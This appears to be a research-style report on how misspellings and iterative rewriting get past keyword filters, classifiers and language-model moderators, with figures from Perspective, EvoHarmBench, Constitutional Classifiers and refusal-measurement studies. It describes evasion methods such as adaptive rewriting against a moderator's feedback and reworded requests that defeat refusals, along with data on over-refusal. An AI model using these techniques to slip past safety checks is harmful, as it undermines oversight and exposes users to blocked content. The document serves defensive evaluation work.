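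A classifier that reads word pieces, such as BERT, splits "badgr" into fragments, as a chatbot's tokenizer does. The fragments keep some of the information, but a small classifier may not be able to recover the word from them. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) argue in *A New Generation of Perspective API* that fixed vocabularies leave classifiers vulnerable to misspellings, emojis and other disguises common on social media.

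A classifier that reads "badgr" one character at a time receives five of the six letters of "badger" in the right order. This avoids awkward word splits, but the classifier still has to learn from examples that "badgr" usually means "badger" and that "badge" doesn't.

### Google's Perspective, from 2017 to its closure

Perspective, a service from Google and Jigsaw, scores how "toxic" a comment is, meaning how likely it is to drive people out of a discussion. In February 2017, soon after its demonstration website opened, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested it in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took nine insulting comments from the site and altered the insults by doubling or swapping letters, or by adding full stops or spaces. The original comments scored 79% to 91% for toxicity, and the altered ones scored 2% to 20%.

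These nine demonstrations don't establish a miss rate. The researchers also found that Perspective was somewhat robust when they altered insults at random, so a user had to find an alteration that worked. But once an alteration worked in one comment, it was likely to work in others.

Perspective gave most misspelled and random words the same score, 34%, as one would expect if it treated all unknown words alike, though the researchers could not inspect the system to check. When they added "not" so that the comments denied the insults, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. In these examples, Perspective behaved rather like a keyword filter, reacting to certain words even when they were negated and missing them when the spelling changed.

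Jigsaw later built a classifier that reads bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter is one byte. At each position, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes and combines them according to their scores. It learns this scoring in training, so it needs no fixed list of word pieces.

Lees and colleagues tested the byte model on English comments in which they replaced letters with readable substitutes and sometimes removed vowels. They raised the chance of changing each letter from 0% to 50% in ten-point steps. The byte model did about as well as the other models on intact text and better than them at every level of alteration, but it also got worse as the level rose.

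Extra training on altered text helped. The researchers trained the byte model on comments in which each letter had a 30% chance of being changed, which leaves only about 12% of six-letter words intact. Its score, the percentage chance that it rates a random toxic comment above a random acceptable one, returned to 86.0, which they describe as a full recovery. A model that reads word pieces reached 84.5 after the same training, about two points below its score on intact text. Reading bytes therefore gave only a small advantage once both models had trained on the same kind of alteration.

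Jigsaw launched the byte model in December 2021 for ten new languages. It kept the existing models for English and the other languages that Perspective already covered, but planned to switch those languages to the byte model later.

Altered spelling was still a problem years later. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective had not significantly improved since the 2017 test, although the paper's own experiments are about negation. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of spelling change in English comments. Perspective's accuracy averaged 67% on the altered text, compared with about 87% on ordinary text. OpenAI's moderation service averaged 58%, compared with about 84%. Guessing would score about 50%.

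Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help customers move to another tool. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

### Twelve rounds of rewriting

Jian and colleagues started with 5,002 real messages from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each had got past a platform's moderation before a user reported it. A language model picked out messages that seemed to disguise their meaning, and professional moderators then wrote down what each one meant. Two people labelled every message and a third checked the result. The messages fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that tries to draw customers elsewhere.

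The researchers grouped messages with similar meanings and disguises into 229 clusters. For each cluster, a program rewrote all the messages, submitted them to the moderator, and revised its approach based on the moderator's decisions and reasons. The program had 12 rounds and kept a revision only if it improved the result for the whole cluster. This process automates what Kaushik and Hasan saw Roblox users do by hand.

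A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and kept the original's harmful meaning. Another language model compared the rewrite with the original and rated how recognisable that meaning was, and the rewrite had to score at least 3 out of 5. Without this rule, the program could have succeeded by making harmful messages harmless.

| Moderator | Original messages missed | Readable evasion after rewriting | Readable evasion, pornographic content only |
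|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 94.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 93.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 96.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 98.5% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 91.7% |

Pornographic content had the highest average evasion rate of the five categories, and abuse had the lowest, at 62.5%. Evasion usually rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so a user might not need all 12 rounds.

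The other six moderators were three much smaller models, each tested before and after fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task) on 5,000 real messages from a moderation platform, half of them harmful. The six averaged 91.2% readable evasion. Fine-tuning lowered the rate from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, but the rate rose slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 91.2% to 91.4%, and for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from 90.6% to 92.5%.

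Fine-tuning worked better on pornographic content, reducing evasion from 98.6% for both Qwen3 models to 79.0% for Qwen3-4B and 89.9% for Qwen3-8B, though DeepSeek-V2-Lite barely changed. Ordinary moderation data may therefore help somewhat with sexual content, but evasion remained high even in the best case.

### How far the 80% figure applies

All the original messages had already escaped at least one platform's moderation, so 38.4% is probably higher than the miss rate for disguised messages in general. The seven models also caught more than 60% of the messages that the platforms had missed, which supports using language models as moderators.

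The moderators were given lenient instructions to pass a message when the evidence was insufficient, partly to avoid blocking innocent users. Jian and colleagues point out that the moderators had the same instructions for the original and rewritten messages, so leniency alone can't explain the increase. It could still explain part of it, because rewriting makes a clear violation less clear, and the moderators were told to pass unclear cases. A stricter moderator might have caught more, but the researchers didn't measure false positives, so the test can't show how many acceptable messages it would also have blocked.

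The automated judge of readability was also rather unreliable. People checked 438 rewrites that had passed the moderators:

| Automated judge's verdict | Rewrites | Still harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful meaning recognisable | 272 | 228 (84%) |
| Harmful meaning not recognisable | 166 | 128 (77%) |

The two percentages are so close that the judge's verdict added little information. Most of its errors were failures to count harmful rewrites, so the researchers treat their evasion rates as conservative. However, people judged 16% of the rewrites it did count to be harmless. Removing the same share from the 80.3% would leave about 67%, before adding back any harmful rewrites it missed.

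The judge also saw the original message beside the rewrite, which makes a disguise much easier to recognise. A chatbot would see only the rewrite, so it might not understand some of the versions that counted as readable. The experiment did not test this.

The result depends heavily on which model rewrites the messages. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the main rewriting model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, achieved 73.0% readable evasion. Qwen3-32B achieved 39.9%, barely more than the 37.1% of original messages that Gemini missed. GPT-5.5 achieved only 12.3%, mostly because it refused, issued warnings or produced harmless text. A typical chatbot user is unlikely to match a program that has 12 rounds and can read the moderator's reasons.

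The rewrites included metaphors and code words as well as altered spelling, and the results don't separate them. All the text was Chinese, which offers ways to disguise a word that English doesn't. The 80.3% figure is good evidence that moderators are vulnerable to persistent rewriting, but it doesn't measure how often an English misspelling gets past one.

### Why moderators miss what similar models can read

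Capable models can usually read lightly altered words, yet similar models are unreliable moderators. Researchers have tested only some of the likely reasons.

A model that does well on reading tests could still be a poor moderator, partly because those tests mostly use random alterations, while adaptive rewriting searches for alterations the model misreads. If a model understands 95 of 100 altered words, users can keep trying until they find one of the other five. Jian and colleagues tested this fairly directly by keeping the moderators and their instructions the same and rewriting the harmful messages. The rate at which those messages passed more than doubled after rewriting.

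Recognising a word is also different from judging a message. *SinoGlyphBench* tested these separately by having 12 models write down the visible text, the intended message and a verdict, in that order, and recording the first step at which each answer went wrong. Depending on how closely the text had to match, 17% to 34% of answers first failed at reading, 10% to 15% at recovering the message and 27% to 39% at the verdict. Models therefore often worked out what a message said but judged it differently from the human annotators.

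Not all of these wrong verdicts were due to the alterations. In a smaller, balanced part of the benchmark, the models agreed with the official labels only about 65% of the time even when the text was intact. Human annotators often disagreed with each other too. A better measure of the damage is how often a correct verdict stayed correct after the characters changed:

| Characters altered | Correct verdicts that stayed correct |
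|---|---|
| Only those in the words that mattered most | 77.3% |
| Only those in the surrounding text | 81.6% |
| Both | 68.3% |

Even when the important words were intact, altering the rest of the message changed nearly a fifth of the correct verdicts. The characters were still legible, since two people identified 99% of them without context. Warning the models about disguised characters raised the share of verdicts that stayed correct by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Telling a language-model moderator to look for odd spelling is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

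A moderator may also need to be more certain than a chatbot before it acts. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that "bagder" means "badger". A chatbot can accept that reading and write the story. Even with the same estimate, a moderator that blocks only when it is at least 90% certain will let the message through. Operators have a good reason to set a high threshold, because false positives add up quickly when most messages are acceptable. But this explanation is conjecture, since neither experiment varied the threshold.

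Missing context is another plausible but untested reason. If a user has been discussing badgers and then writes "more about the bgr", the chatbot can work out the word from the earlier conversation. A moderator that receives only the latest message has much less information to work with. Both experiments gave the moderators each text on its own, and neither compared results with and without a conversation.

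The moderator may be a smaller model than the chatbot. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) notes that language-model moderators are typically 5 to 10 times slower than classifiers. Users have to wait for the moderator, so an operator has an incentive to choose a small one.

Some evidence suggests that larger models are better moderators. In EvoHarmBench, the evasion rate was 91.2% for the small models and 80.3% for the leading ones. But these groups differ in more than size, and Qwen3-8B did only one percentage point better than Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning. A larger moderator would probably help, but the leading models' results suggest that it wouldn't be enough.

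### What happens when users can try again

The earlier calculation about repeated attempts at a keyword filter also applies to a moderator that catches 90% of altered requests. If a user tries 12 versions of a request, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

| Share of versions caught | At least one of 3 passes | At least one of 12 passes |
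|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 27% | 72% |
| 99% | 3% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

At a 90% catch rate, limiting a user to three attempts cuts their chance of getting a request through from 72% to 27%. For this reason, Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users after repeated failures.

Real attempts are probably not independent. Versions of the same request are similar, so a moderator that catches one may catch most of the others. If a moderator catches every version of half of all requests but only 80% of the versions of the other half, its average catch rate is still 90%, but the chance that at least one of 12 versions passes is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹²), or about 47% instead of 72%.

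Users are more likely to succeed if they learn from each block. They can also reuse what works. Hosseini and colleagues found that alterations carried over from one comment to another. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites for each of three moderators and submitted them unchanged to the other two. Between 49% and 55% passed with their meaning intact, compared with 72% to 77% on the original moderator.

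The 72% figure therefore illustrates why one-attempt tests can mislead, and is not a forecast. To find the real figure, an operator would have to record sequences of attempts by the same user.

### Training on altered text

Developers can add altered spellings to a classifier's training data, though Hosseini and colleagues thought it impractical to include every variant of every word. A classifier doesn't need every variant if it can generalise, but recent results suggest that classifiers generalise better to new examples of the kinds of alteration they were trained on than to other kinds.

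Kang and colleagues tested this with nine kinds of alteration, six of which changed the spelling. Classifiers trained on one kind did well on it but usually did worse on the others, sometimes no better than chance. Training on all nine kinds together raised average accuracy to 85.9%. Adding them one after another without revisiting the old ones gave only 78.3%, because training on new kinds partly undid what the classifier had learned from earlier ones. An operator that updates a classifier for each new trick should therefore keep examples of the old ones to train on.

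The paper's own system, ContiGuard, also learns the kinds of alteration one after another, but it keeps some old examples. A language model generates a possible meaning for each altered text, and the classifier uses this along with the text. The table compares ContiGuard's accuracy on the six spelling changes with that of the two commercial services.

| Alteration | Perspective | OpenAI's moderation service | ContiGuard |
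|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | 77% | 66% | 86% |
| Repeated letters | 65% | 52% | 87% |
| Swapped letters | 70% | 61% | 85% |
| Removed letters | 61% | 56% | 84% |
| Look-alike symbols | 65% | 51% | 90% |
| Letters hidden by asterisks | 63% | 59% | 83% |

ContiGuard had an advantage because Kang and colleagues trained it on the same kinds of alteration they used in the test. It averaged 86.5% across all nine kinds, or 82.0% without the language model's suggestions. That is only slightly better than training on everything at once, so most of the benefit comes from the varied training data.

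They also tested ContiGuard on a separate collection of altered text that people had written online. It did better on this text than on the artificial alterations, which the researchers attribute to people altering words less severely. This is encouraging because training on artificial data can evidently help against real users. But the collection was fixed, and its writers were not responding to ContiGuard's decisions.

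Classifiers for other languages have similar limits. After training on altered Korean text, a classifier in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* still misclassified 27% of texts with changes based on sound and 29% of those with changes based on shape. The error rate was 35% for changes to spacing and syllables, and 36% for added symbols and emojis. Górski and colleagues trained their Polish classifier on text that included look-alikes and symbol substitutions, but both remained among its main weaknesses. It also did badly on hateful sentences with added spaces.

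Training a classifier on altered text can make it worse at judging ordinary text. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested this by training classifiers on one adversarial example (a text changed to make a classifier fail) for every three ordinary texts. On one collection of comments, this lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 6.1 percentage points for BERT and by 10.9 for a related model, RoBERTa. BERT's accuracy had been 94.9%, so its error rate more than doubled.

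On a second collection, the same training raised accuracy on adversarial examples by 45 points for BERT and 59 for RoBERTa. On the first collection, switching off two of BERT's attention heads worked better than the training. It raised accuracy on adversarial examples from 0% to 66% and lowered accuracy on ordinary text by only 0.2 points. The best method therefore depends on the data, and an operator has to recheck accuracy on ordinary messages after any change.

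If only the harmful training examples have altered spelling, a classifier might learn to treat bad spelling as a sign of harm. It would then block messages from children, people with dyslexia and anyone typing in a hurry. Adding acceptable messages with the same alterations to the training data should reduce this risk. *SinoGlyphBench* also warns against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm.

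### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares each text with an altered version of itself, so that differences in subject or tone can't affect the result. *PL-Guard* (2025) does this for Polish with 900 altered texts, each containing 1 to 20 random changes, such as typing errors and swapped letters. This tests accidental errors reasonably well, but it doesn't represent users who learn from each block. Twenty changes could also make a short message unreadable, so a person should check that the altered texts can still be read.

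To measure false positives, the test also needs many acceptable messages, both intact and altered, including questions about health and sexuality that contain blocklisted words. Kumar and colleagues recommend measuring missed violations, wrongly blocked text and delay together, since improving one often makes another worse. Their employer, Enkrypt AI, sells one of the compared products, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

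A test on a small sample can miss a false positive rate that is high enough to matter. If a check blocks none of *n* acceptable messages, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With 900 acceptable messages and no errors, that upper limit is 0.33%, or about 3,300 wrongly blocked messages in the earlier example of a million. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 acceptable messages with no errors.

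Some kinds of alteration should appear only in the test data. Otherwise, the result may show only that the classifier has learned the tricks in its training data. The test should include alterations written by people as well as artificial ones, with separate results for spelling changes, code words and metaphors, because each needs a different fix.

To measure the effect of retries, testers should give every check the same number of attempts and the same feedback that a real user would get, and report the success rate after each attempt. They should also have more than one person or program rewrite the messages, because in EvoHarmBench the evasion rate against a single moderator ranged from 12% to 73% depending on which model did the rewriting.

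A test of a chatbot's moderator should also include the chatbot, the earlier conversation and the operator's actual blocking threshold. Testers can then count how many altered requests pass the moderator and how many of those the chatbot interprets correctly. If neither recognizes an altered spelling of "badger", the moderator has missed it, but the user won't get a story about a badger.

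## What do the model's own refusals and a check on the reply add?

If "Tell me about the badgr" passes both the keyword filter and the moderator, the model may still refuse the request. If the model answers, the operator can check the reply before the user reads it. Either step can stop a request that the filter missed, because neither relies on finding "badger" in the user's message.

### Why a refusal can survive a misspelling

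A model's refusal depends on the meaning it recovers from the request. If the model reads "badgr" as "badger" and has learned to refuse requests about badgers, it can refuse the misspelled request just as it would the correctly spelled one.

Altered spelling can get past a model's refusals, even though a model that can read the request well enough to write the story should also be able to refuse it. This can happen because models learn to read and to refuse at different stages. They learn to read from an enormous amount of text, some of it badly spelled, and developers then train them to refuse with far fewer examples. A model may therefore understand a form of text that its refusal training never covered. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) identifies this mismatch as one of the main reasons safety training fails.

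### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined vectors inside three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, taking one from the end of the user's message and another from the end of the markers that chat software adds after it. At the end of the message, the vectors for harmful requests that the models answered mostly resembled those for harmful requests they refused, so the models had evidently distinguished harmful from harmless. At the end of the markers, the vectors for the answered requests resembled those for harmless requests instead.

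The researchers confirmed the difference by taking harmless requests, adding a question about whether the request could cause harm, and changing the vectors. The models tended to answer yes when the vectors were shifted towards those of harmful requests, but still tended to answer no when they were shifted towards those of refused requests.

These experiments didn't include misspellings. A model that answers a misspelled request may have missed the harm, or recognised it and failed to refuse. In the second case, a check on the model's own vectors could help. Zhao and colleagues built such a check, Latent Guard, which performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate classifier.

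### How much refusals change with the wording

Recent evaluations give some idea of how stable refusals are, though they mostly change a request's wording or language, not its spelling. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 370 harmful requests about subjects such as violence, fraud and hacking in four other forms, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. They sent all five versions of each request to five models.

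Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in their original form but an unsafe answer in at least one other form. Chance doesn't explain this, because no safe answer became unsafe when the researchers sent the original requests five times to two of the models.

No form was the most dangerous for every model, and when changing the form had a clear effect, it usually made the model safer. For example, DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe answers fell from 18.9% to 6.8% when the requests became indirect questions. The danger is that a user can try several forms of the same request. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the original requests, and no other form had a higher rate, but 27.8% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of the five forms.

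The models were also inconsistent on harmless requests, refusing 6% to 18% of them in at least one new form after answering the original. Zhou and colleagues didn't test sexual content, and three of their four new forms relied on the same Chinese translation software, so the percentages may not apply to English misspellings.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found a similar pattern in two GPT-4-series models. The models refused more than 94% of prompts overall, but about a third of the prompts they had refused got through in at least one slightly reworded version. Both figures can be true because each prompt had several versions. If 100 refused prompts have six versions each and 6% of the 600 versions get through, the 36 successes could come from 36 different prompts. Some requests for text such as ransom notes got through after rewording, but none for working malware did.

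Training a model to refuse more readily can make it refuse harmless questions too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested a way to reduce these false refusals. It split each refusal used in training into a stock statement, such as "I can't help with that", and an explanation. Training on the explanations alone led to fewer false refusals and no consistent rise in harmful answers across four model families and four further safety tests.

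### The reply usually contains the plain word

If the model doesn't refuse, a check on the reply may still work. Someone who asks about a "badgr" will usually get an answer about a "badger", because models normally write in standard spelling. A single blocklist entry can then catch the reply, whichever of the 4.2 million variants the user typed. It can also catch the answer to "Which striped animal lives in a sett?", a request with no altered word. But a model can also reply in altered spelling, and then an exact match fails again.

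A keyword filter on replies still can't test for meaning, so it can block a refusal. If the model answers "I can't talk about badgers", a filter that matches substrings finds "badger" and replaces the explanation with an error notice.

### When ChatGPT couldn't write certain names

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, stop partway, delete what it had written and show an error message, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). The user then had to open a new chat, as Cuthbertson reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024). A few other names had the same effect, including those of the law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

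The evidence suggests that the block checked replies. Zittrain wrote that ChatGPT broke down if his name was the answer to a question, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), which he directs, so the user's message didn't need to contain the name. 404 Media reported that the "David Mayer" error appeared even when users asked indirectly, such as by giving the name backwards. A filter that looked for the exact name in the request would have missed the reversed version, but a reply that followed the instruction would have contained the name spelled normally.

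The block also stopped innocent conversations. According to 404 Media, typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, even mid-conversation. Matching on a name alone can't distinguish between people who share it, or between a false accusation and a question about someone's work. According to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*, ChatGPT refused to acknowledge the name of one user who had set it to "David Mayer".

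OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it fixed the problem. Deccan Herald reported that the other names still caused the error. OpenAI would not comment on individual cases but said ChatGPT sometimes withheld information about people to protect their privacy.

Legal risk may also explain the name filter. ChatGPT had falsely accused Turley of sexual harassment and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, of bribery. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* argues that OpenAI hard-coded the names to avoid nuisance threats. In a comment on that article, the journalist Benj Edwards dated the filter to April 2023 and linked it to a settlement with Hood. OpenAI's reported statements don't confirm this.

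Even a crude block on the name David Mayer affected only a small share of conversations, because few mention him. Sexual terms are much more common in innocent conversations, so blocking them the same way would cause many more errors.

### A larger blocklist for replies

Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues (2025) developed *FLAME*, a more careful blocklist for a medical chatbot's replies. It converts each word to its dictionary form, so "badgers" becomes "badger", then looks for exact matches in a list of at least about 100,000 phrases, each up to three words long.

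The researchers created the list by having a language model write messages on forbidden topics, then extracting phrases from them. They deleted every phrase that caused a false alarm in 20,000 acceptable messages. This helps avoid false alarms on words such as "alcohol" and "drug", which a medical chatbot has to allow but which also occur in forbidden conversations.

In a test of 9,178 messages, FLAME caught 90.9% of those on forbidden topics and wrongly flagged 1.38% of the rest. In live use, it took an average of 4.3 milliseconds per message and used a tenth of a processor core.

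In this test, 98.7% of FLAME's flags were correct, but 54% of the messages broke the rules, far more than most services would see. In the earlier example of a million messages with 10,000 requests for badgers, the same detection and false-positive rates would give 9,090 correct blocks and 13,662 wrong ones, so only 40% of the blocks would be correct.

The researchers also used an automated method that sends many altered versions of a harmful request until one succeeds. The table gives the method's highest success rate against each model.

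| Model | Without FLAME | With FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat Max | 27.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.7% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.5% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93.1% | 47.2% |

These results are good evidence for checking replies, since FLAME reduced the success rate of the altered requests without having to recognise them. But it worked best with GigaChat, the model that wrote the messages used to build its list, and much less well with Claude. Bakulin and colleagues therefore advise building a list for each model. They give no separate results for sexual content.

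### Which text should the check read?

An operator can check the request, the reply, each of them separately, or the whole conversation as one text. Each option gives the check different information:

| Text checked | What the check can catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | A plainly worded request, before the model spends time on a reply | An altered spelling, or a harmless request that leads to a forbidden reply |
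| Reply only | The plain word in an answer to an altered request | A reply that makes sense only with the request, such as "Yes, at night" |
| Request and reply, separately | Anything that either check would catch alone | A meaning that depends on both texts |
| Whole conversation | A word divided between messages, or a code word explained earlier | Content that the check misjudges even with the context |

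Only a classifier or language-model moderator can use the earlier conversation to work out what a code word such as "old stripy" means. Searching more text doesn't enable a keyword filter to do this.

Every extra check also raises the chance of a false alarm. Bakulin and colleagues calculate that if a check wrongly flags 1% of messages, the chance of at least one false alarm in five replies is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Checking the five requests as well raises that chance to just under 10%.

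This calculation assumes that errors are independent. In live use, the share of sessions with a reported false alarm was only about 1.8 times the rate per message, though users may not have reported every error. Users who mostly discuss safe subjects may never trigger the check, while someone with an unusual medical problem could trigger it repeatedly.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

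The most extensive tests of these designs come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. They covered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not sexual content, so their error rates don't show how well the same systems would handle erotica.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier for requests and another for replies. A written "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model uses it to generate training examples. The researchers add paraphrases, translations and other altered versions of these examples. The reply classifier updates its score after every token and stops the reply once the score passes a threshold.

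In one test, 405 people were invited to try to defeat a prototype. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing, nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it unusable as a product.

A later version, designed to block information about chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% when applied to the prototype's broader set of rules.

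They also compared the safeguards on a 10% sample of the queries from the prototype test:

| Safeguards | Queries that obtained substantial harmful detail |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and a check on requests | 2% |
| Refusal training and checks on both requests and replies | 0.5% |

The check on replies stopped about three-quarters of what remained after the check on requests. Refusal training appears to have added very little, but this comparison probably understates its value. The participants wrote their queries for a model that already had this training, so they had reason to avoid wording it would refuse.

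Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that separate classifiers for requests and replies could miss harmful content when its meaning depended on both. They replaced the two with one that reads the reply together with the conversation. This required 50% more computation, so they added a first stage that uses less computation, screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to the main classifier.

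In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on vectors the chatbot's model has already produced. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's score.

| System | Computing cost compared with separate classifiers | Serious failures per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 18.71 | 0.073% |
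| One classifier for the conversation | 150% | 8.85 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.78 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 5.05 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the final system costs less to run is stronger than the evidence that it is more secure. Testers found 13 serious failures in about 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers, and one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the separate classifiers' failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of one or none.

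The probe could be especially useful against altered spelling because it uses vectors in which the model may already have rebuilt the intended word. A separate classifier has to match "badgr" to "badger" without those vectors. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and a separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers, which helps explain why the combination worked well. They didn't report a test on misspellings. An operator that rents its model from another company may also have no access to the vectors.

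### Delay, withdrawn text and innocent replies

The safest way to check a reply is to finish the check before showing any of it. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, the user then waits at least six seconds for a 300-token reply. Most people would notice this delay in a chatbot that normally shows words as the model produces them.

A keyword filter can avoid most of the delay by holding back only the last few letters. If the reply so far ends in "badge", the next letter could complete the blocked word "badger", so the filter waits before showing those five letters. A classifier can't rely on this method because a scene may become explicit only after several paragraphs, when the user has already read the beginning.

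Stopping a reply partway leaves the earlier text on the screen. Deleting that text, as ChatGPT did with the blocked names, doesn't help if the user has already read it. This is a particular problem when the user is a child. The software that stops the reply can also fail. In Anthropic's prototype test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, so operators need to test the whole system, not just the classifier.

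A keyword filter on replies can also block health advice even when the question got through, because the answer to a vaguely worded question may be full of medical terms for parts of the body. Classifiers can make similar mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found that their system's false positives were more noticeable in chemistry, the harmless subject closest to chemical weapons. A classifier that blocks erotica would probably have the same problem with sexual health.

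Fiction is difficult to check because an acceptable romantic scene and an explicit one can begin the same way. Anthropic's reply classifier uses the beginning of a reply to predict whether the whole will be harmful. A similar classifier for sexual content might stop a scene that would have ended with a kiss. Waiting longer before stopping a reply would prevent some of these mistakes, but users would see more of the scenes that do become explicit.

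An operator could ask the model for a milder version of a blocked reply instead of ending the chat. The user would wait longer, and the operator would have to pay for and check a second reply, but someone with an innocent question would be more likely to get an answer.

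## Where else does safety work rely on exact matching, and when is it sound?

Researchers and companies also use exact matching to count a model's refusals, clean its training data and find known illegal images. It works much better for some of these tasks than others, and the reasons help explain what a word list can still do in a chatbot.

### Counting refusals by stock phrases

To measure how often a model refuses, researchers may send it hundreds of requests and have a program search the replies for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry". The program counts any reply with a listed phrase as a refusal, so it makes the same two kinds of error as a keyword filter. It wrongly counts "I can't resist a badger story, so here it is" as a refusal, and it misses refusals such as "Let's talk about hedgehogs instead".

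*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) describes replies of the first type. When asked about a moral dilemma, GPT-4o sometimes apologised and wrote that it couldn't give a straightforward answer, then discussed the dilemma at length. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) searched only the start of each reply, which would not prevent this error. Its list also includes "no,", so it would count "No, badgers don't hibernate" as a refusal.

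Exact matching can also miss a model's refusals because of a single character. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) compared how three models responded to prompts about Americans and North Koreans. In one set of 360 replies, the search pattern found 71 refusals but missed 20 from Llama 3.1 8B, because they contained a curly apostrophe and the pattern had a straight one. By that count, Llama seemed to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as those about Americans. Normalising the apostrophes raised the count to 91 and the ratio to 1.76. The original pattern had missed most of the difference between the two groups, even though nobody had tried to evade it.

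In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) checked their phrase patterns for detecting refusals against the majority verdict of three people on 200 replies to cybersecurity questions. The patterns matched 50% of the replies, the people judged 35% to be refusals, and the two methods agreed on 80%. These figures imply that the patterns wrongly matched 35 replies and missed 5 real refusals. One pattern was "could be used for", which a helpful answer about security might easily contain.

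Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but this may not follow. The patterns flagged only 12.2% of the 2,390 replies as refusals, so the sample of 200 probably contained more flagged replies than a simple random sample would. If the sample was half flagged and half unflagged, its error rates would mean that about 102 of the 291 flagged replies in the full set were not refusals, and about 105 of the 2,099 unflagged ones were. These errors would nearly cancel out, leaving the total number of refusals almost exactly right.

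### Phrase matching and human judgement

Phrase matching did very badly when Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared automatic scoring methods with human ratings in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. People rated 1,361 replies to forbidden requests, most of them reworded to get past a model's refusals, on how much of the forbidden help each reply gave. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 for the comparison.

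| Method | Average score minus human score | Average size of error | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| Language model asked whether the reply was a refusal | +0.354 | 0.407 | −0.291 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the different ways of rewording a request matched the human raters' ranking, from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). The phrase-matching ranking tended to be the reverse of the human one.

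Phrase matching gives full marks to any reply without a stock phrase, even a nonsensical one. Based on the first two figures in its row, scores that were too high made up about 92% of its total error. The rest came from scores that were too low, for replies that gave some help but also contained a stock phrase. A language model that judged only whether a reply was a refusal also did badly, so part of the problem was checking only for refusal, however the check was done.

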